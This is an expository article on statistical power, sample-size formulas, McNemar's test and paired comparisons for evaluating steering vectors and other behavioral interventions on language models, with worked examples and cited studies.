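# Statistical power and item selection when evaluating behavioral interventions on language models

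## Interventions, test items and the meaning of statistical power

An intervention is a deliberate change to a language model, or to the text it receives, meant to make the model behave differently. To find out whether an intervention worked, researchers usually run the model with and without it on a set of prompts and compare the scores. Statistical power is the probability that such a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. It depends heavily on the number of prompts, which ranges from fewer than a hundred to many thousands in current tests.

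### The main interventions

The simplest intervention is a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's text. It does not change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and so changes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model edit also changes weights, but the researcher tries to alter only one fact or behavior.

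A steering vector works on activations instead, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The researcher adds a fixed direction to them while the model runs, which makes a behavior more or less likely. In contrastive activation addition, a common recipe that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tests on four models, the researcher starts from prompts with two opposed answers, one showing the behavior and one not. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers:

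$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two answers to prompt $i$, $x$ is an activation during normal use, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. Raj also rescales the vector so that strengths are comparable across behaviors. Steering is appealing because a vector needs only some examples, while fine-tuning by reinforcement learning needs large datasets and expensive training (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026).

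Researchers rank these methods on shared tests. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting steered two Gemma models best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, did poorly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought their performance close to that of a fine-tuning baseline on the same benchmark by choosing and labelling the features differently.

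### Two questions about every intervention

An evaluation of a behavioral intervention measures two effects. The control effect is the change in the targeted behavior, and the capability effect is the change in abilities that the intervention should leave alone. A behavior is a named tendency, such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers measure it with a group of items, each of which is one scored question or prompt. Capability needs separate items. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, measures capability with general benchmarks that do not overlap with its control items.

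An intervention can produce the intended behavior but greatly reduce a model's capability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-language request into a steering vector. The tests used 14 requests, such as being funny or concise, and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Another language model scored the behavior on a scale up to 5. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Auto Steer raised the behavior score from 2.78 to 3.34 but lowered accuracy from 64% to 46%. Putting the request in the prompt raised the behavior score only to 2.98 but did not reduce accuracy.

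A loss of 18 points is easy to detect, but many losses are far smaller. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which contrastive activation addition at moderate strength lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. Whether a test can detect losses of that size, or modest gains in behavior, depends on the number of items.

### What a score estimates

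Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer on 50 of 100 prompts. The 50% score is exact for those prompts, but it is only an estimate of how sycophantic the model is, because a different set of 100 equally good prompts would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by treating the items as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of possible items. The quantity of interest is then the average score over that population. The researcher has to define the population, which for a sycophancy test might be all prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to assess it.

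Few benchmark builders draw items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of them, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available. Error bars therefore reflect the chance involved in drawing these items rather than similar ones, but not any difference between such items and real use, which can be large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers type.

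Sometimes only the exact items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. Fixing the set of questions removes data noise. If the models also answer the same way every time, no noise remains, and a model with 52 right answers out of 100 is better on that test than a model with 50. But a lead of two is very weak evidence about other questions of the same kind, because the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50 out of 100 a standard deviation of about 5 questions.

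The US standards agency NIST has adopted the same distinction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on the fixed set of test questions benchmark accuracy and performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and NIST's *New Report* on the work notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who test interventions nearly always want to draw conclusions about all similar prompts, not just the ones they tested.

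### The basic terms, in one yes/no example

For example, a researcher might run a model on 100 yes/no prompts with and without a steering vector, scoring each response 1 if the model gives the sycophantic answer and 0 if it does not. Adding the vector leaves the score unchanged on 75 prompts, raises it from 0 to 1 on 15, and lowers it from 1 to 0 on 10. The net change is +5 percentage points, and the disagreement rate, the share of prompts whose score changes, is 25%. This is a paired comparison because the researcher analyzes the difference between the two scores on each prompt.

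An intervention normally shifts the model's behavior in the intended direction on some test items and in the opposite direction on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes earlier work in which a steering vector had a strong effect on some prompts, no effect on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on still others. Item-level effect variation is how much an intervention's true effect differs from one item to another.

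The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true population value through the luck of the draw. For a paired comparison it is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 - 0.05^2}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

The estimated change in sycophancy is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from −4.8 to +14.8 points. If the researcher repeated the whole test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true change. This interval is consistent with either a large increase in sycophancy or a small decrease.

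The null hypothesis is that the true change is zero. A significance test rejects it when the estimate is too far from zero for chance to explain it well. The false-positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and researchers usually set it at 5%. With a standard error of 5 points, the cutoff is 9.8 points in either direction. The observed change of 5 points is below the cutoff, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis, but the vector may still have had an effect.

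Power is defined only for an assumed true effect. If steering adds 5 points, estimates from repeated tests scatter around 5 with a standard error of 5, and only about 17% of them pass the cutoff. If it adds 10 points, power is roughly one half, and at 14 points it reaches 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%, so for this test it is 14 points. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it is always about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many items. Sample-size formulas start from a target effect and give the number of items needed to detect it.

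Imprecise measurement can look like damage when a study sets a strict limit on capability loss. Raj tuned each steering setting, fixed it, and then tested it on fresh items. A setting passed only if the confidence interval for the behavior gain lay above zero and the lower end of the interval for each accuracy change stayed within an allowed loss. Of the settings that steered at all, 37.5% passed with an allowance of 1 point and 72.7% with an allowance of 3. The lower pass rate probably reflects both real harm and noise. The fresh capability sets had between 1,172 and 1,500 questions. If steering changed the score on 5% of 1,500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely, the interval would typically extend to 1.1 points below zero even with no true loss.

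### Why low power exaggerates

A test with low power misses real effects and exaggerates the ones it detects. In the example above, an estimate must be at least 9.8 points in size to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant estimate is therefore at least 1.96 times too large. Significant estimates average about 12.5 points in size, or 2.5 times the true effect, and slightly under 1% of them have the wrong sign.

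Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named this factor the exaggeration ratio, which is the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%. Their main illustration is a survey of 2,972 people which suggested that very attractive parents have more daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first-borns, against 48% for everyone else. The standard error was 3.3 points, while known influences on the sex ratio move it by about 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, the survey would be far too small to detect it reliably, and a significant finding would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

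Lakens (2025) objects to these calculations in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calling the sign-error concept incoherent. He would rather teach researchers about the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that reaches significance (9.8 points in the example). Gelman replied that the method exists to show what goes wrong when people select results for significance. The two disagree about the best tool but agree that such selection inflates effect estimates. A reader of a steering paper can use either approach by checking whether the reported effect only just clears the cutoff. Researchers can avoid selecting for significance by reporting every estimate with its interval, whether or not it is significant.

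### Underpowered comparisons in 2020 and since

Concern about power in language research is older than most work on steering. In 2020 Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined comparisons on GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tasks. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers, 57 of them claims of improvement. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues therefore used past results to predict how large a typical gain would be and how often two models would agree item by item, and from these they estimated what each test set could detect. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

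| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below what each set could reliably detect. Only 46% of the reported improvements had adequate predicted power. These figures are rough because they come from regressions rather than the original item-level results. They also apply to particular trained models, so they don't include the variation that retraining would add.

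Card and colleagues also looked at human ratings, which matter for any intervention on open-ended text. Of 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. Their simulations suggested that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, would usually detect a difference only if it was at least a fifth of the rating scale. Machine translation experiments had better power. A typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point in BLEU, the field's usual score.

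One of their worked cases resembles a test of a mild intervention. Two models agree on 90% of 500 items, and one is truly 2 points better. Power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, most of them from the later years, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even on a large benchmark, differences between models may not be statistically significant. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed published MMLU scores, each based on 14,042 questions, for nine models from 2024 and earlier. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a correction for testing all 36 pairs. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3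 points, and all would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had access only to overall scores, and a paired analysis of item-level results might have separated more of the models.

Safety tests have more trouble reaching adequate power because the behavior they look for is rare. Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a halving of a model's rate of harmful answers, from an assumed 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. Power depended heavily on the starting rate, and at 8%, half of the suites had enough.

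Even reported error bars may be too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests in which one language model grades another, as in many steering experiments. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also included variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions.

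## How many items a paired before-and-after comparison needs

A short formula gives the number of items needed for the simplest paired comparison, which tests one intervention on one behavior with one answer per item.

### The sample-size formula

Let $D_i$ be the score on item $i$ with the intervention minus the score without it, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these differences across the population of items. With $n$ items, the average difference has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

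With a 5% false-positive rate, the cutoff for significance is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is $\delta$, 80% of estimates land above a point 0.84 standard errors below $\delta$. Power is therefore 80% when that point sits exactly at the cutoff, so $\delta$ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In general:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

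Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value for the false-positive rate (1.96 for 5%) and $z_{\beta}$ is the value for power (0.84 for 80%). The square of their sum is 7.85. Raising power to 90% increases it to 10.5, which requires 34% more items. A stricter false-positive rate also requires more items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for systems that route requests in twelve languages, uses 1% instead of 5%, which raises the sum from 2.80 to 3.42 and the number of items by about half.

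The formula assumes that the items are independent. Groups of related items need a correction, and averaging several answers per item reduces $\sigma^2$.

The effect $\delta$ should be the smallest change that would matter to the researcher. An estimate from an earlier small study is a poor substitute, because low power exaggerates the estimates that reach significance. In the 100-prompt example, the true effect is 5 points, but the significant estimates average 12.5. A follow-up planned to detect 12.5 points would use about 126 items, while detecting the true effect takes about 780.

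### Yes/no scores and McNemar's test

When every score is 0 or 1, the difference on an item can only be +1, 0 or −1. Its square is 1 on every item whose score changes and 0 on the rest, so the average square is the disagreement rate $d$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives:

$$\sigma^2 = d - \delta^2, \qquad n = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting the same effect can therefore take very different numbers of items. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of sycophantic answers by 5 percentage points. If it changes only 5% of answers, all toward sycophancy, about 150 items are enough. If it changes 40% of answers, with 22.5% becoming sycophantic and 17.5% ceasing to be, the test needs about 1,250.

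The standard significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items whose score stays the same. If the intervention has no average effect, each changed item is equally likely to have gone up or down, like a fair coin. With $b$ items going up and $c$ going down, the test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

In the 100-prompt example, 15 scores went up and 10 went down, so $z = 5/\sqrt{25} = 1$ and the p-value is 0.32. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed when the null hypothesis is true.

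Only changed items count, so it helps to plan around how many items will change and how unevenly those changes will split between the two directions. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) makes this point for clinical trials, where power depends on the share of changed pairs that favor the new treatment. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, includes a refusal test with 50 matched pairs of prompts. Detecting a 3-to-1 imbalance takes about 30 pairs with different outcomes, so 60% of the test's pairs would need to differ.

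The version of McNemar's test above uses a normal approximation. The exact version computes the coin-flip probabilities directly, and the mid-p version subtracts half the probability of the observed result from each tail of the exact calculation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was too conservative, with a false-positive rate that averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, when the target was 5%. The normal version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and it had nearly as much power as the normal version.

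The choice between the normal, mid-p and exact versions of the test can decide whether a result counts as significant. In one published example, 161 cancer patients received further treatment after a stem cell transplant. Sixteen went into complete remission and six went out of it. The p-value is 0.033 with the normal version, 0.035 with mid-p and 0.053 with the exact test. For a small paired test of an intervention, mid-p is a good default.

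McNemar's test measures the net change, so effects in opposite directions cancel. In simulations, *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias in clinical AI agents, found that the test almost never detected an effect whose direction alternated from case to case. A steering vector that makes responses more sycophantic on half the prompts and less sycophantic on the other half would therefore appear to have no effect, which is a reason to report the disagreement rate next to the net effect.

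### The smallest effect a test can detect

Solving the formula for $\delta$ gives the minimum detectable effect. Dropping the $\delta^2$ term, which is usually small compared with $d$, simplifies this to about $2.80\sqrt{d/n}$. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in percentage points, for 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Items | 10% disagreement | 25% disagreement | 40% disagreement |
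|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not reachable | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

An effect cannot be larger than the disagreement rate, since every point of net change requires at least a point of changed answers. With 50 items and 10% disagreement, the rule gives 12.5 points, which exceeds the maximum possible effect of 10 points. About five answers change in such a test, and even if they all change in the same direction, the mid-p test has only 57% power. The 8.9 points for 100 items is also rough, because nearly every change would have to go in the same direction.

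The table does not apply when the behavior is almost absent or almost universal before the intervention. If a model never gives the sycophantic answer, an intervention can only add sycophantic answers, so the disagreement rate equals the effect. The mid-p test then needs at least five changed items to reach significance, and an 80% chance of getting at least five requires an expected count of about 6.7. The minimum detectable effect falls to about 13 percentage points with 50 items, 7 with 100, 1.3 with 500 and 0.7 with 1,000. The same figures hold when an intervention removes a behavior from a model that always shows it.

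If a model already refuses every prompt in a set, no steering vector can raise the refusal rate, so the test cannot detect whether a vector makes the model more likely to refuse. If the model refuses 95% of the prompts, the rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

A near-universal baseline can also make an intervention look weaker than it is. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model. Text inserted at the start of the model's reasoning argued either that a request was harmful or that it was innocent. Arguing harm made the model refuse harmless requests, but arguing innocence made it comply with 0 of 7 harmful ones. This is weak evidence that the model can be moved only toward refusal. It had firmly refused those seven requests to begin with, and by a rule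 of thumb that Reblitz-Richardson applies, the true compliance rate could be as high as 43%. With a graded series of stronger arguments, the model complied with 6 of 10.

### Estimating the disagreement rate in advance

A researcher has to estimate the disagreement rate before running the test, and published rates vary widely. In *PolyRoute*, the five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on an average of 3.6% of items. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested whether changing one concept in an input altered models' decisions, the rate was 5% to 20%. That study used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs per concept, and the biases it detected averaged 3.4 points. At 20% disagreement, a single test can detect a difference of about 2.5 points with 2,500 pairs, or about 4.5 points with 766. Because the study corrected for testing dozens of concepts per model, the smallest differences it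 could detect were larger than these.

The largest collection of disagreement rates comes from model compression, which saves memory, usually by storing weights at lower precision. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median disagreement rate was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. Detecting a change of 3 points requires about 1,050 items at the median rate and between 560 and 1,960 across the middle half.

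Equal scores do not imply low disagreement. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where Singh found identical accuracy, the two models got different items right. Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more items. The median disagreement rate was 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on the easier MMLU.

A gap between two models is therefore hard to judge without the disagreement rate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives item-level counts for the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The first- and second-ranked models were 1.18 points apart and disagreed on 3% of questions, so 1,697 questions would be enough to detect a gap of that size. The fifth and sixth were further apart, at 1.88 points, but disagreed on 26% of questions, so detecting their gap takes 5,787.

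The minimum detectable effect therefore depends on which systems are compared, so a benchmark has no single value. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a report on small decision-making models, uses a test set of 111 items that can detect differences of about 10 points between two training runs of the same recipe. Unrelated systems disagree more often, so a difference between them must be 12 to 20 points to be detected.

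Compression is a mild change, and a strong steering vector may alter many more answers. The safest way to estimate the disagreement rate is to run a pilot with the actual intervention, on items that the main test will not reuse. The estimate will be rough. If 25 of 100 pilot answers change, the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 34%. Planning for 34% instead of 25% raises the number of items needed to detect a 5-point effect from about 780 to about 1,070.

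### Miller's 969 questions, and two ways to get the formula wrong

Miller's paper contains a much-simplified example of the same calculation. Miller asks how many questions are needed to detect a difference of 3 points between two models, and assumes that the difference has a variance of 1/9:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 1/9}{0.03^2} \approx 969$$

Miller uses this example to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The example assumes that scores are probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, rather than yes/no scores, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which would need only 727 questions. The figure of 969 is an arithmetic slip, since it is correct for a variance of 1/9.

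For yes/no scores, a variance of 1/9 corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 11%, close to Singh's median for compression. So 1,000 questions is a reasonable minimum for detecting a 3-point difference when an intervention changes few answers. Detecting the same difference takes about 2,170 questions at 25% disagreement and about 3,480 at 40%.

An unpaired formula overestimates how many items a paired comparison needs. If each version of the model answered a separate set of questions, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two versions' variances. When both answer the same questions, the variance is that sum minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. As Wang observes, models with similar accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions, so pairing often greatly reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 leaderboard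 comparisons, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula gave a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

Kotawala misreads Miller as the source of the unpaired formula. Miller does give an unpaired standard error, for readers who have only two separately published scores, but the sample-size formula in Miller's equation 9 is paired and subtracts the covariance. For yes/no scores with one answer per item, it is equivalent to the formula Kotawala recommends. The factor of 2.15 measures the benefit of pairing, not an error in Miller's formula.

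The opposite mistake gives too few items. Kotawala's example compares two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their item scores. The correct paired sample size is 1,028 items. A researcher with only an unpaired calculator might multiply its answer by 0.70 to allow for the correlation. If the calculator returns 736, the result is 515 items, which is about half the correct number and gives the test a power of only 51%.

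Kotawala reports that Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all give 736 items. An unpaired comparison of 65% with 60% needs about 1,470 items for each model, twice the 736 needed to compare one model with a fixed standard. The list of sources is doubtful, because the two-sample function in pwr includes that factor of two and should return about 1,470. Multiplying 1,470 by 0.70 gives roughly the right paired answer. The mistake is easy to avoid with any tool by computing the variance of the paired difference directly.

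### How often leaderboard gaps are too small

Kotawala applied the paired formula to two public leaderboards. On the first, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had taken four tests, giving 40 pairwise comparisons. Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved. These were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every comparison with a larger gap was resolved. On the second, MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions.

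An unresolved comparison can still be statistically significant, because a gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors to count as resolved but only 1.96 to be significant. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro gaps, between the eighth- and ninth-ranked models, has a p-value of 0.008. Kotawala acknowledges that labeling a single comparison "resolved" or "unresolved" adds no information to its p-value. The label is useful for showing how large a benchmark would have to be to detect similar gaps reliably.

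Kotawala tested the formula on real data from three of the 40 comparisons by repeatedly drawing random samples of the recommended size and running McNemar's test on each. Between 79.6% and 82.7% of the samples gave a significant result, close to the 80% target.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026), an audit of video question answering, shows how unreliable a comparison on too few items can be. Lin compared ways of choosing which frames of a video to show a model, an intervention on the input. On the first 200 questions of a benchmark, Lin's method beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points. The two methods disagreed on 37 questions, so the minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points. On all 900 questions, the gain shrank to 1.2 points and was not significant. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, and the effect had the opposite sign in 35.8% of them. Papers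 in this area commonly report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

### What changes below a few hundred items

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which holds that the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well these intervals work with few items. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known accuracies and counted how often the interval contained the true value. For a single model, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

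The usual interval fails when every item gives the same result. If a model refuses all of 20 harmful prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A Wilson interval, which is built for proportions and available in standard software, runs from 84% to 100%. In a paired test where no answer changes, the usual interval for the effect contains only zero, but after 50 unchanged items the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 7%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, were also too narrow on small samples in these simulations.

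For one model's score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between them, because all the other methods they tried did badly at small sample sizes. They provide a Python library for it. Bayesian methods depend on the starting assumptions, but in their checks, intervals from mistaken assumptions were generally no worse than the usual ones. They give no minimum sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the data.

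Fagerland and colleagues, by contrast, found that the normal version of McNemar's test behaves well with 100 pairs or fewer, and Kotawala's simulations found the same at 500. These findings are compatible because McNemar's test only has to be accurate when the true effect is zero, the case for which its standard error is calculated, while an interval has to be accurate whatever the true effect is, including when nearly all answers change the same way. A small study can therefore use the mid-p test to judge whether there is an effect and a Bayesian interval to show how large it may be.

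The sample-size formula is still a good first approximation for planning at these sizes. A researcher who expects fewer than about 20 changed answers should check the power by simulation.

### Comparing two interventions

Researchers often want to know which of two interventions works better. A common shortcut is to test each against the unmodified model and favor the one with a significant effect. This can easily mislead. Suppose two steering vectors, A and B, are tested on the same 200 prompts:

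| Comparison | Scores up | Scores down | Net change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against the unmodified model | 44 | 24 | +10 | 0.015 |
| B against the unmodified model | 37 | 25 | +6 | 0.13 |
| A against B | 24 | 16 | +4 | 0.21 |

Vector A has a significant effect and vector B does not, but the direct comparison gives little evidence that A is better. The p-values in the first two rows fall on either side of 0.05, but the gap between the vectors is still only 4 points.

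The right method is to test the difference itself. On shared items this is simple, because the unmodified model's score cancels out:

$$(A_i - M_i) - (B_i - M_i) = A_i - B_i$$

Here $A_i$, $B_i$ and $M_i$ are the scores on item $i$ under vector A, under vector B and without either. The researcher runs McNemar's test on the scores under A and B and ignores the unmodified model. The same sample-size formula applies, using the disagreement rate between A and B. In this example that rate is 20%, so detecting a true 4-point difference takes about 970 prompts.

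Testing both vectors on the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference between A and B is 3.1 points here, but it would have been about 5.6 points if each vector had been tested on a separate set of 200 prompts. Readers who compare effects from two papers with different test sets face this larger error, as well as any effect of differences between the prompts.

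Reblitz-Richardson reports making this mistake in research on what drives refusal. The experiments replaced some of a model's activations with those from a matched request and measured how much refusal changed. In an analysis of 11 pairs of requests, one replacement's effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another's did not, which suggested that the model relied on different features in the two cases. A later analysis with 23 pairs compared the sizes of the effects and supported only a weaker conclusion, that a partial replacement changed refusal less than a full one. Reblitz-Richardson recommends computing a confidence interval for the difference between two effects, or for the difference between two ratios when the outcomes are on different scales.

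### Why power from the observed effect is circular

Power is meant for planning a test, but researchers sometimes calculate it afterwards by treating the observed effect as the true one. In *The corruption of power*, Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen (2023) write that researchers in physiology usually do this when a study finds no significant effect and they want to argue that the sample was too small.

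The calculation cannot support that argument, because it only restates the p-value. If the observed effect is $z$ standard errors from zero, the power to detect an effect of that size, called the observed power, is the probability that a new estimate, drawn from a distribution centered on $z$, exceeds 1.96. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always means an observed power of 50%, because half of the new estimates would fall above the cutoff. A p-value of 0.005 means 80%. Every result that is not significant has an observed power below 50%, regardless of how many items the test used.

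The observed power in the 100-prompt example is 17%, which gives no information about whether steering works. The same result could easily occur if the true effect were zero, and the observed power would still be 17%.

High observed power is equally uninformative. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-use agents leak private information, reports in an appendix a retrospective power above 99.7% for its main comparisons. One of them is a rise in leakage from 14% to 98%, which was already plainly significant. The appendix also reports that, with 117 cases, the main study could detect differences of 11.7 points with 80% power. This figure is useful because it does not depend on the observed effect.

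After a test, a researcher can use the observed disagreement rate to calculate the minimum detectable effect, as Lin does, because this rate measures the noise in the comparison, not the size of the effect. A confidence interval is usually more informative. The interval in the 100-prompt example, for instance, makes a 20-point effect implausible.

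## Repeated answers and imperfect graders

The variance $\sigma^2$ in the sample-size formula comes partly from real differences between items. The rest comes from randomness in the model's answers and from grading mistakes.

### Two sources of variance

A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer to one prompt 60% of the time, and a steering vector raises this to 70%. If the researcher samples one answer with the vector and one without, the score rises 28% of the time, falls 18% of the time and otherwise stays the same. The true effect on this prompt is +10 points, but the difference measured from a single pair of answers can only be +100, 0 or −100.

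Sampling $K$ answers from each version and averaging them gives a better estimate. The variance of the item-by-item differences is then:

$$\sigma^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect across items, and $\tau^2$ is the average variance within an item, summed over the two versions. Miller gives a slightly more general form of this formula that allows a different number of answers from each version.

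With one answer per item, randomness in the model's answers to the same item also raises the disagreement rate. If a model's probability of giving the sycophantic answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, two runs of the same unmodified model disagree on a third of them. A pilot should therefore run the unmodified model twice to measure how much disagreement arises without any intervention.

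### What repeated answers can remove

Miller's example has 198 items, a within-item variance of 1/6 for each version and a between-item variance of 1/9. Miller reports that going from 1 to 10 answers per item lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points; exact calculation gives 13.3 and 7.6. The last column of the table shows how many items would give the same precision with one answer each.

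| Answers per item | Total answers from each version | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Equivalent number of single-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 13.3 | 198 |
| 2 | 396 | 10.5 | 317 |
| 4 | 792 | 8.8 | 453 |
| 10 | 1,980 | 7.6 | 609 |
| Unlimited | – | 6.6 | 792 |

Repeated answers cannot lower the minimum detectable effect below 6.6 points, because they do not reduce the between-item variance, $\omega^2$. They are also inefficient here, since 609 items with one answer each give the same precision as 198 items with ten answers each. The value of 1/9 used for $\omega^2$ reproduces an arithmetic error in Miller's 969-question example. The correct value, 1/12, would give a minimum detectable effect of 12.9 points with one answer per item, 6.8 with ten and 5.7 with an unlimited number.

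The analysis has to average the answers to each item and then compute the standard error across items. Treating the 1,980 pairs of answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the correct 2.7.

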